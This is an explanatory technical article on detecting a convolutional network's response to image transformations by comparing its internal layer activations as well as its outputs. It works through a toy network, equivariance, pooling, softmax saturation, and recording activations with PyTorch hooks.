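# Detecting a convolutional network's response to input transformations from its internal layers

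## Activations, transformations and how the two are compared

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that turns a grid of pixel values into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new array of numbers from the one before it. Engineers often want to know how a network responds to a controlled change in the image, such as moving an object slightly to the left or dimming the light. They usually run the network on the original image and the changed copy, then compare the two predictions. According to *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023), most earlier work compared only the predictions. The arrays from the intermediate layers can be compared too, and they can differ greatly even when the predictions are the same.

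### One image through a small network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what these arrays are. The input image, from *Convolutions for Images* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, is a black bar on a white background. It has six rows of eight pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, and every row is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The first layer is convolutional. It slides a filter (or kernel), which is a small grid of weights, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The textbook's filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. Two equal neighbouring pixels give 0, a step from white to black gives 1, and a step from black to white gives −1, so each row of the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. Each output row has seven entries because a filter two pixels wide fits into a row of eight pixels in seven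 positions.

A second filter, with weights −1 and 1, produces the same rows with the signs reversed. Each filter produces one channel, and the channel's two-dimensional array is called a feature map. The two channels together make up the layer's activation tensor, the array of numbers a layer produces for one image. Here it measures 2 channels by 6 rows by 7 columns, or 84 entries. Real layers are far bigger. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* describes a layer with only 1,792 parameters whose 3×3 filters produce 64 channels from a colour image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a border of padding to preserve the size, that layer's activation tensor has about 3.2 million entries.

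In this toy example, each channel represents one kind of edge only because someone chose the weights by hand. In a real network, training sets the weights, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* notes that training makes channels jointly useful. Edge detection may therefore correspond to a weighted mixture of channels rather than to any single channel.

The next step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The first channel becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 in every row and marks the bar's left edge. The second becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and marks the right edge.

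Max pooling then slides a window over each channel separately and keeps the largest entry in each window. With a 2×2 window and a stride (the step from one window to the next) of 2, three windows fit across and three down, with the seventh column left over, so the new activation tensor is 2 by 3 by 3. Each row is 1, 0, 0 in the first channel and 0, 0, 1 in the second.

A last pooling step takes the maximum of each whole feature map, which leaves two numbers, both 1. (Modern classifiers more often take the average.) A final linear layer turns the two numbers into a logit, or score, for each class. Suppose the logit for "bar" is twice their sum, minus 2, and the logit for "no bar" is always 0. For this image the logits are 2 and 0. Softmax converts them into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing by the total, which gives "bar" an output confidence of $e^2/(e^2+e^0) \approx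 0.88$. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the confidence is so close to 1 that even large changes in the logits barely affect it.

### Transformations

A transformation is a defined change to the input image. Geometric transformations, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale, move the content. Photometric transformations, such as changes of brightness, contrast or colour, alter pixel values without moving the content. Blurring an image or covering a patch of it also moves nothing, so both are treated as photometric when comparing activations. The distinction matters because each entry of a feature map still corresponds to the same spot in the picture after a photometric change, but generally not after a geometric one.

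If we shift the bar one pixel to the left and fill the gap on the right with white, each row reads 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. After ReLU, the 1 in the first channel moves from column 2 to column 1, and the 1 in the second channel moves from column 6 to column 5. Both responses stay inside the same pooling windows, so the pooled values don't change and the confidence is still 0.88.

Shifting the original bar one pixel to the right moves the left edge's response into a new pooling window. The right edge's response lands in column 7, which no window covers, so the second channel is zero everywhere after pooling and the confidence falls to 0.50. Column 7 is left over only because of this toy example's dimensions, but the effect of a shift generally depends on where the response starts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* moves a single response across a 4×4 feature map and finds that, with 2×2 pooling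 and stride 2, a one-pixel sideways shift leaves the pooled output unchanged for half of the starting columns and moves the pooled response by one position for the other half.

### Invariance and equivariance

Activations are invariant to a transformation $T$ if they stay the same when the input is transformed, so that $a(T(x)) = a(x)$, where $a(x)$ denotes the activations that an image $x$ produces. For example, adding 0.2 to every pixel of the bar image changes neither edge map, because the filters only take differences between neighbouring pixels.

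*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early approach that counted a neuron as invariant if it stayed active under the transformation, so a neuron whose activation fell from 1 to 0.5 could still count as invariant. Requiring equal activations is stricter, and trained networks usually meet that condition only approximately, which is why the size of the difference needs measuring.

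Equivariance means that an input transformation $T$ changes the activations in a predictable way: $a(T(x)) = T'(a(x))$, where $T'$ is the corresponding transformation of the activations. For example, moving the bar one pixel left moves its edge responses one column left. The two changes can also look different. In an example from Quiroga and colleagues, rotating the input slides the feature map sideways. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ leaves the activations unchanged. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) define it the same way in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*.

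This definition is very easy to satisfy if $T'$ can be any function. Quiroga and colleagues point out that a suitable $T'$ always exists when the network's mapping is invertible, and that convolutional networks are approximately invertible. So a claim of equivariance is informative only if $T'$ is restricted. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) requires it to be linear. For shifts, the textbook has a stricter requirement that the feature map move by exactly the same offset as the image.

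Convolutional layers meet that requirement for whole-pixel shifts because they apply the same filter at every position. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) argue in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* that they don't meet it for fractional shifts, even without pooling and with borders ignored. In the toy network, shifting the image half a pixel by averaging neighbouring pixels adds a grey pixel at each sharp edge, and a response of 1 in one column becomes 0.5 in two columns. Max pooling then passes on 0.5 instead of 1, and the confidence drops to 0.50, although a full-pixel shift in the same direction left it unchanged.

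Borders cause a separate problem because many layers pad the image with zeros to keep the output the same size. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* applies a 3×3 filter of ones to a uniform 5×5 image with such padding. The output is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. An object that moves towards the border can therefore produce different activations because of its position alone.

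### The comparison formula

The basic comparison fits on one line. The internal response at layer $l$ is

$$D\big(a_l(x),\; a_l(T(x))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $T$ is the transformation, and $T(x)$ is the transformed copy. Layer $l$ produces the activation tensor $a_l(x)$ when the network receives $x$. The tensors $a_l(x)$ and $a_l(T(x))$ are the paired activations. The difference function $D$ turns them into one number or a map. It might take the largest absolute change in any entry (the max difference) or the average absolute change over all entries (the mean difference), and the choice can alter the finding.

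In this formula $x$ is always the input to the whole network, even when $l$ is a layer deep inside it. The formula therefore measures how a change to the input image affects the activations at layer $l$, which is the quantity of interest here. Quiroga and colleagues also describe ways to isolate part of the network, either by transforming the input to a single layer and looking only at that layer's output, or by removing the early layers and transforming the input to the rest.

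These results for the toy network use the max difference as $D$ and don't correct for movement. The network's confidence in "bar" for the original image was 0.88.

| Transformation | Response after ReLU | Response after pooling | Confidence in "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar one pixel left | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Bar one pixel right | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Every pixel value halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 added to every pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

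Two rows end at 0.88, but the first layer changed in only one of them. Two others end at 0.50, one because the shift to the right wiped out one channel and the other because the halving weakened both. Lin and colleagues similarly object that output-level tests in general treat the network as a black box and cannot distinguish a representation that has lost geometric information from one that has re-encoded it.

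The first row also shows why feature maps need to be aligned before they are compared when the transformation is geometric. The response of 1 after ReLU comes entirely from the edges having moved. Shifting the feature maps back by one column before comparing them makes the difference zero wherever the two maps overlap. Without this alignment, a perfectly equivariant layer appears to be strongly disturbed by the transformation.

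### Three meanings of "where"

Asking where a network responds to a transformation can mean asking which layer, which channel, or which place in the image responds, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The layer is the depth at which the paired activations differ. In the toy example, the response to the left shift is present after ReLU and absent after pooling. Comparing outputs alone can show that a change reached the output, but not where it began. If the outputs are the same, the comparison can't show whether a change arose in an earlier layer and then disappeared.

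When the bar moved right, only the second channel of the activation tensor went to zero after pooling. The output doesn't show which channel changed, because each logit mixes all of them. Losing the first channel would have produced the same 0.50.

The place is a position in the image, and here the receptive field comes in. The receptive field of an entry in an activation tensor is the region of the input image that can influence it. In the toy, an entry of the first layer has a receptive field of two pixels, and an entry of the pooled layer has one of two rows by three columns. For a stack of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_i$ and strides $s_i$, the width of the receptive field is

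$$r = 1 + (k_1-1) + s_1(k_2-1) + s_1 s_2(k_3-1) + \dots + s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{L-1}(k_L-1).$$

Each layer widens the receptive field, measured in pixels of the original image, by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Three layers of 3×3 filters have a receptive field 7 pixels wide with strides 1, 1, 1 and 15 pixels wide with strides 2, 2, 1. After five layers of stride 2, neighbouring entries of a feature map lie 32 pixels apart in the image, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, so a deep layer can locate a response only coarsely. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives formulas for tracing an entry back to the exact pixels that feed it. A single comparison of outputs does not locate the response in the image, but repeating it with the object in many places can show at which positions accuracy suffers.

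### The steps in order

1. Choose the transformation and its strength. A shift of one pixel and a shift of twenty are different tests.
2. Record the activation tensors for the image and its transformed copy at several layers, and note whether each recording comes before or after ReLU. A change from −3 to −1 exists before ReLU and not after it.
3. Align the paired activations if the transformation is geometric. A purely photometric change needs no alignment.
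4. Measure the internal response with a stated difference function.
5. Compare layers, bearing in mind that activations in different layers can have very different scales, so that a raw 0.5 in one may be a bigger disturbance than a raw 5 in another.
6. Locate the response by finding the channels and positions that changed most and tracing those positions back to the image.
7. Test whether the response affects the prediction, by altering the activations in question and checking whether the logits move. The toy's first layer responds to the left shift as strongly as to the right shift, and only the right shift changes the prediction.

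## What output confidence shows and what it hides

A test of a network's output can examine the accuracy over a set of images, the predicted class for each image, the confidence in that class, or the logits behind the confidence. The probabilities are computed from the logits, the predicted classes from the probabilities, and the accuracy from the predicted classes, and each step loses some information.

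### Sensitivity curves

A sensitivity curve plots a network's output against the strength of a transformation. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf drew such curves for AlexNet and ResNet, two convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. They transformed the test images of one class at increasing strengths and recorded the accuracy and average softmax output at each. The transformations included shifts, rotations, zooming, blur, noise and contrast changes. Each plot showed the three classes with the highest softmax output, so a reader could see which class overtook the correct one.

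Both networks behaved similarly. Enough noise switched the prediction to another class, though the amount needed varied by class. Rotation generally cut the softmax output sharply, but the output recovered at 180 degrees for objects with mirror symmetry and stayed flat throughout for oranges. The flat curve is weak evidence that the network is invariant to rotation, since a rotated orange looks much like the original. Averaging over a class also hides how confidence varies between images. An average of 0.5 could mean that every image has a confidence of 0.5, or that half are at 1 and half at 0.

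Newer benchmarks use the same kind of curve to compare models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy under nuisance shifts, which are changes to an image that shouldn't affect its class. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny falls from 92% with no shift to 77% at the strongest shift. A large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained with the CLIP method starts lower, at 87%, but falls only to 82%. A test at a single strength could therefore rank either model higher.

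Accuracy can also stay the same while many predictions change. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, tested an AlexNet they had adapted to recognise 200 bird species. Mirroring the photographs left to right changed the predicted species for 14% of them, yet accuracy was 62.56% both before and after. Predictions that became right offset those that became wrong, and a change from one wrong species to another doesn't affect accuracy.

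Counting changed predictions avoids this problem, but the count depends on how the experimenter makes the transformed copy. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift changed the top class about 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the prediction changed in only 5.5% of cases for ResNet-50. They cropped each image from a slightly larger photograph and moved the crop by one pixel, which resembles a small turn of the camera. The 2018 experiments included images shrunk and placed inside a larger frame, and this may account for part of the gap because the networks were not trained on images in that format.

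### Translation-sensitivity maps

A shift has a direction as well as a size, so a single curve can't describe it fully. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a two-dimensional version, the translation-sensitivity map. The test images were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each centred in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels. Kauderer-Abrams moved a digit by every combination of −10 to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, and ran each copy through the network. The value of the map at the shift $(k_x, k_y)$ is

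$$S(k_x,k_y) = \frac{\lVert z(x) - z(T_{k_x,k_y}(x)) \rVert_2}{m},$$

where $z$ is the vector of ten final scores, the numerator is the Euclidean distance between two such vectors, and $m$ is the median distance between the score vectors of different classes. A value of 0 means that the shift left the scores unchanged. A value of 1 means that it moved them as far as a typical change of class would. Averaging the maps over many digits gives one map per class, and averaging over all shifts of the same length turns a map back into a curve.

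Kauderer-Abrams used these maps to find out what makes a network tolerate shifts, comparing five small architectures, each trained once on centred digits and once on the same number of randomly shifted ones. Training data mattered most. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive to shifts than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained only on centred digits.

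In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) used the same range of shifts, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 copies of each image. They replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In one experiment they varied the filter width and used no padding in the convolutional layers, so the final feature maps ranged from 1×1 to 3×3. They could not compare maps of different sizes directly, so they compared the networks' ten outputs instead. On MNIST, the network with 1×1 maps was clearly the least sensitive to shifts. Map size made little difference on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but none of the networks in that experiment had 1×1 maps.

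*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás et al., 2026) plots accuracy instead of score distance at each shift. The standard VGG-16 network loses an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy over shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, relative to the unshifted images. A variant called Multi, which feeds spatial averages of its feature maps to the classifier, loses 5. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, accuracy rose and fell periodically, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling width. Measuring outputs at each shift can therefore give a strong hint about the network's internal mechanism.

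### Softmax saturation

Kauderer-Abrams compared scores before softmax, while Bunne and colleagues plotted probabilities after it. The difference is large when a network is very confident. If class 1 has the highest logit, its confidence is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)}}.$$

Only the leads $z_1 - z_j$ over the other classes appear in this expression. Once the leads are large, the sum is close to zero and the confidence is close to 1, which leaves it almost no room to move. Here is what happens with three classes when a transformation repeatedly lowers the first logit by 4:

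| Logits | Lead over the second class | Confidence in the first class |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 2, 0) | 10 | 0.99995 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 6 | 0.9972 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.867 |
| (0, 2, 0) | −2 | 0.107 |

The first cut removes 40% of the lead but lowers the confidence by less than 0.003, which is too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. The third cut is the same size in logits, but it lowers the confidence by 0.76 and changes the predicted class. The slope of the confidence with respect to its own logit is $p_1(1-p_1)$, which is about 0.00005 in the first row and 0.12 in the third.

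The exact confidences still contain this information. Their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$, fall from 9.87 to 5.87 between the first two rows, which matches the cut of 4. But both confidences become 1.00 when stored to two decimals, and 32-bit floating point rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17.

Trained networks do saturate in this way. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 an image from one of its classes and a photograph of a house number, which belonged to none of them. The network's confidence was 1.0 for the first image and 0.99 for the second. A score computed directly from the logits, $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. Neither image is a transformed version of the other, but a transformation that lowered the score by the same amount would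 be just as hard to see in the confidence.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the confidence, exactly unchanged. For example, adding 3 turns the logits (12, 2, 0) into (15, 5, 3). This multiplies every exponential by $e^3$, and the factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. Conversely, if two inputs have identical probabilities, their logits can differ only by a constant added to all of them, because $\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this fact in a proof.

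### What logits recover and what they miss

Comparing logits reveals both the shrinking lead and the common shift, but it can exaggerate the common shift. The Euclidean distance between (12, 2, 0) and (8, 2, 0) is 4, while the distance between (12, 2, 0) and (15, 5, 3) is about 5.2, although only the first change brings the prediction closer to flipping. Comparing leads shows how close the prediction came to changing. The common level is still worth recording because it contributes to the score that separated Liu and colleagues' two images.

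Logits can also hide changes in the features. In most classifiers the last layer computes them as $z = W^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of features from the layer before, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant vector. The logits stay the same if a transformation changes $h$ by a vector $v$ in the null space of $W^\top$, meaning that $W^\top v = 0$. The toy network has one such direction. Its logit for "bar" depends only on the sum of the two pooled values, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. This is why losing either the left or the right edge gives the same confidence of 0.50.

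Large networks have many more such directions. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *ViM* that real images differ along these directions. They used a score based on the share of the feature vector that lies outside the null space to tell photographs of textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random texture as more unusual than a random ordinary image, was 95.5%, higher than for the scores they tested that used only logits or probabilities.

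### Equal activations guarantee equal outputs, but not the reverse

The relation between internal activations and outputs runs in one direction, and a short proof shows why. Call a set of activations a complete cut if every path from the input to the output passes through it. Let $c(x)$ be the activations in the cut for an image $x$. The rest of the network computes the output from $c(x)$ and fixed weights, with no other access to the image, so the output is $f(x) = g(c(x))$ for some function $g$. If $c(T(x)) = c(x)$, then

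$$f(T(x)) = g(c(T(x))) = g(c(x)) = f(x).$$

The proof also implies that if the outputs differ, the activations must differ somewhere in every complete cut, so a changed output proves that the network responded internally at every depth.

The proof assumes that the network does the same calculation both times. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, has to be off, and batch normalisation has to use stored averages instead of averages over the current batch. The activations must also be exactly equal, because later layers can amplify a small difference.

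To guarantee an unchanged output, the feature maps must be equal before alignment. When the toy network's bar moves one pixel right, shifting the post-ReLU feature maps back one column makes them match the original maps wherever they overlap. The confidence still falls to 0.50, because the pooling layer receives the maps unaligned. A zero difference after alignment shows only that the layer is equivariant.

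Skip connections make it easy to mistake an incomplete cut for a complete one. A residual block, the building block of ResNet, passes its input through convolutional layers and adds the original input to the result through the skip connection. Suppose the block's input is 3 for one image and 4 for its transformed copy, and the convolutional branch produces 0 for both. Anyone who records only the branch sees no difference, but the block's outputs are 3 and 4. A complete cut must either include both the branch and the skip connection or come after the addition.

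Longer skip connections can bypass most of a network. The U-Net, which labels every pixel of an image, copies feature maps from early layers straight to late ones. Lin and colleagues describe these connections as a "structural bypass" that brings back spatial detail, which a recording of only the U-Net's narrow middle would miss. The Multi variant of VGG-16 poses the same problem because it sends averaged features from after each max-pooling layer directly to the final classification layer. Its last convolutional layer is therefore not a complete cut, unlike the combined vector that enters the classification layer.

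An unchanged output doesn't imply unchanged internal activations. In the toy network, moving the bar left changes the activations after ReLU but not the output. The same can happen in trained networks. Shifman and Weiss checked whether a one-pixel shift changed which of about 1,300 images of the same class was closest to the test image in feature space. ResNet-50 kept its predicted class in 94.5% of cases but its nearest neighbour in only 76.0%, so the features can change enough to alter a search result while the label stays the same. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how far the features moved, since a tiny movement can swap two neighbours that are almost equally close.

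The size of these hidden changes varies widely. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, studied models that answer questions about images. In one of them, shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials and moved the internal representation by an average of 4.1% of the distance between unrelated images. Rotating the image moved it by an average of 8.8%. Pasting text over the image moved it by 78%, though this figure comes from the representation of freely written answers, so differences in wording may account for part of it. The movement behind a stable answer was therefore fairly small for ordinary geometric changes.

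### Lost or re-encoded information

Lin and colleagues object that output tests can't show whether information has been lost or re-encoded, meaning that it is still present but in a form the later layers can't use. This objection matters most when a transformation damages a prediction.

Suppose a layer produces the features (2, 0) for one image and (1, 0) for another, and the final layer uses only the first number. After a rotation, network A produces (0, 0) for both images, while network B produces (0, 2) and (0, 1). The final layer receives 0 in all four cases, so A and B give identical outputs. Swapping the two features in B restores the original values, so retraining the final layer alone could repair the network. In A, both images now have the same features, so no later layer can distinguish them.

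One therefore has to examine the internal layers, but not every comparison of them is enough. For the first image, the maximum difference is 2 in both networks, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. Telling them apart requires checking for a consistent mapping between the original and transformed features across many images, which Lin and colleagues designed their SEIS scores to do.

A stable output does not show that a network has a sound representation of the object, because it can also come from a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Comparing internal activations is of limited help in detecting this, since the activations that respond to grass will also be stable if the transformation leaves the grass alone.

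### The case for testing outputs

Output tests need no access to the inside of a model. An online classifier may return only a label and a confidence, and the label is enough to count changed predictions. Outputs also take up little storage, since an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 per image, while a single early activation tensor can have millions of entries.

Output confidences also make it easy to compare very different models. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, evaluated 150 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their measure, effective invariance, is zero if the predicted class changes and otherwise $\sqrt{p \cdot p_t}$, where $p$ and $p_t$ are the confidences for the original and the transformed image. It can be computed without correct labels and correlated strongly with accuracy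 across the models, with coefficients above 0.9 for rotation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between softmax outputs, correlated strongly with accuracy on only one of four test sets.

Effective invariance has weaknesses too. Like any other use of confidence, it saturates, so the first two rows of the table above would score 0.9986, close to perfect. It also gives a low score to a network that is equally unsure about both images, even though the network's response did not change, so some of the correlation may reflect confidence more than invariance. Still, comparing raw activations could not have covered those 150 models so simply, because their layers differ in number, shape and meaning. Lin and colleagues ran their scores on several architectures, but they list better ways of comparing representations across architectures as future work.

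A well-chosen transformation can also make an output test demanding. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures how often a vision transformer keeps its prediction after a random shift. Under whole-pixel shifts, the baseline model kept its prediction for 91.4% of images, and an earlier redesign called APS did so for 100.0%. Under half-pixel shifts, APS fell to 94.0%, a weakness found without inspecting feature maps. The paper's own design scored above 99% on both kinds of shift.

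The main reason to measure outputs is that people act on them. Rodner and colleagues chose to study outputs partly because results about hidden activations are hard to relate to classification accuracy. Later layers can cancel a large internal response, leaving the decision unchanged, so a separate experiment is needed to find out whether a given response matters. Changes in the output can also be useful in themselves. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) proposes using the divergence between a network's outputs for an image and its transformed copy to detect predictions that are likely to be wrong.

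However, what counts as the output depends on the user. Shifman and Weiss tested features as well as labels because many systems now reuse a trained network's features for other tasks. Someone running an image search on those features sees the changed nearest neighbour and has no use for the stable class label.

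## Recording paired activations and aligning them

The difference between paired activations should come from the transformation alone. Active dropout can add other differences, as can a black border or slight blurring in the transformed copy. Movement is a separate problem, because a feature that has only moved looks as if it has changed in other ways.

### Recording the activations

Both images go through the same network with the same fixed weights, and the earlier conditions on dropout and batch normalisation still apply. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, `model.eval()` meets both conditions by putting the network in inference mode. People often also use `torch.no_grad()`, which saves memory by not tracking gradients but does not turn off dropout.

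The two images also need identical preprocessing, and it matters at which step the transformation is applied. In one test in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss chose a square within a photograph, moved it by one pixel, and resized the crops to the network's input size. If the square is 448 pixels wide and the network takes 224, the input shifts by only half a pixel. Transforming the image after resizing avoids this. Preprocessing can also remove a transformation. Subtracting each image's own average cancels a uniform increase in brightness, while subtracting a fixed constant, as most ImageNet pipelines do, preserves it.

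One pass per image is enough to record every layer. PyTorch lets the user attach a forward hook to a layer, a small function that runs whenever the layer produces an output:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        saved[name] = output.detach().clone()
    return hook

model.eval()
for name, layer in model.named_modules():
    if isinstance(layer, torch.nn.Conv2d):
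        layer.register_forward_hook(keep(name))

with torch.no_grad():
    model(x)
    original = dict(saved)
    model(transformed_x)
    changed = dict(saved)
```

The call to `clone()` is easy to forget, but without it the recorded values can be those after ReLU instead of before it. This happens because many networks apply ReLU in place, which overwrites the convolutional layer's output in memory.

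Recording activations before ReLU captures changes among negative values, which ReLU removes before the next layer receives them. Lenc and Vedaldi recorded activations directly after the linear filters because they found it harder to model how the non-negative values after ReLU change. Recording in the middle of an operation can also help. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) split max pooling into taking the maximum at every position and then discarding some of the results, and recorded the activations after each step. Only the discarding step broke shift-equivariance.

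Running the unchanged image twice is a quick check of the whole set-up. The differences between the two sets of activations should be zero, or tiny if the graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order. Larger differences mean that dropout or some other random step is still on.

### False responses from borders and interpolation

Zero padding makes activations depend partly on position, as the earlier example of a uniform image showed. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that preventing convolutional layers from using absolute position makes them more equivariant to shifts.

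The simplest control is to ignore every entry whose receptive field reaches the padding. After three 3×3 layers with stride 1, this drops three entries on each side. In deep layers, every receptive field may reach the padding, leaving no entries. For small images, Zhang instead used circular padding, which fills the padding with values from the opposite edge, and shifted the images circularly too. This removes the border but changes the network, so the result no longer exactly describes the original.

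A shift also leaves a gap on one side of the image. Filling it with black creates a sharp edge that the original didn't have, and edge filters respond to it. Taking both images as crops of a larger photograph, as Zhang did for ImageNet, avoids this. Real content then enters on one side and leaves on the other, so the comparison should cover only the region common to both crops. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tile the image into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out the centre. If the tiles are plain copies, this gives the same pixels as a circular shift. The mosaic removes the black border but can leave a visible seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet. Repeating the test with a different fill is a useful control, because a response that depends on the fill comes at least partly from the border.

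Rotating an image by 30 degrees, or shifting it by half a pixel, requires interpolation, which computes new pixel values from neighbouring ones and blurs the image slightly. Flips, quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts only rearrange pixels, so they are safer choices. When interpolation is unavoidable, repeating the measurement on the raw pixels shows how much of the difference interpolation causes.

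Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran this control with a score that is unaffected by rearranging pixels. On 29 by 29 pixel images, the raw-pixel difference was exactly zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at other multiples of 22.5 degrees. The features of a network built to be equivariant to these rotations differed by about three times as much. Both differences disappeared on a 113 by 113 grid, so the coarse grid had caused the entire apparent response.

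### Aligning a shifted feature map

A single row of pixels shows why alignment matters. A filter that subtracts each entry from the next one turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. Shifting the original row right by one gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

Comparing the two outputs entry by entry gives a maximum difference of 1 and a mean difference of 2/7. If the edge had vanished from the second output, the maximum difference would still be 1, but the mean difference would be only 1/7. So a feature that moves raises the mean difference twice as much as one that disappears.

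Alignment undoes the expected movement before the comparison. If $T'$ is the change that the transformation $T$ should cause in the activations, the aligned response is

$$D\big(a_l(x),\; T'^{-1}(a_l(T(x)))\big).$$

Here $T'^{-1}$ moves the second output left by one. The six overlapping entries are then 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 in both outputs, so the max and mean differences are both 0. The seventh entry has no counterpart and is excluded from the comparison. Filling it with a zero would be harmless here but could create a false response in a feature map with more nonzero entries.

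In deeper layers, a shift of $d$ pixels should move a feature by $d/s$ entries, where $s$ is the total stride, the product of the strides up to that layer. With a total stride of 4, a shift of eight pixels corresponds to two entries, which is easy to align. A shift of three pixels corresponds to three quarters of an entry, which can't be undone by shifting the activations a whole number of entries.

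### What pooling does to a shift

Pooling the edge map in pairs, with the larger entry of each pair kept and the seventh entry left over, makes the problem concrete:

| Shift of the signal | Before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

A two-pixel shift moves the pooled response by exactly one entry, so moving it back by one entry gives a difference of zero. A one-pixel shift should move the response by half an entry, which is impossible, and here the response stays where it was. But the shift from the second row to the third is also one pixel, and it moves the response by a full entry, so no single alignment rule for one-pixel shifts works for both.

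Pooling can change the values as well as their positions. In an example from Zhang, pooling 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input is first circularly shifted by one, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which no shift can align with the original output. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example, in which the rising signal 0, 1, 2, 3, ... becomes 1, 3, 5, ... after pooling, while its shifted copy becomes 2, 4, 6, ...

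Subsampling, which keeps only every $n$th entry, breaks translation equivariance. Taking the maximum over each pair of neighboring entries at every position would be equivariant, because the same operation applies everywhere. But keeping only the even positions, for example, makes the result depend on whether a feature falls on an even or an odd position. Convolutions with a stride above 1 have the same problem.

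In 2018, Azulay and Weiss traced trained networks' sensitivity to shifts back to this step. They noted that signal-processing researchers had described in 1992 how a subsampling system can be exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of its subsampling factor. That factor is 60 in InceptionResNetV2, so exact equivariance holds for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ two-dimensional shifts.

A classifier may be invariant to shifts even if its feature maps aren't exactly equivariant. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Finer detail appears in the samples as a false coarse pattern, called aliasing. Azulay and Weiss proved that if a feature map is smooth enough to avoid aliasing, its sum over all positions doesn't change when the image shifts, even after subsampling. A classifier that averages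 each feature map before its final layer would then be invariant to shifts.

Zhang (2019) addressed this by blurring the feature map before subsampling. In the example above, the maxima at every position are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring them with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and keeping every second entry gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 everywhere for the shifted one. The largest difference between the two outputs falls from 1 to 0.25.

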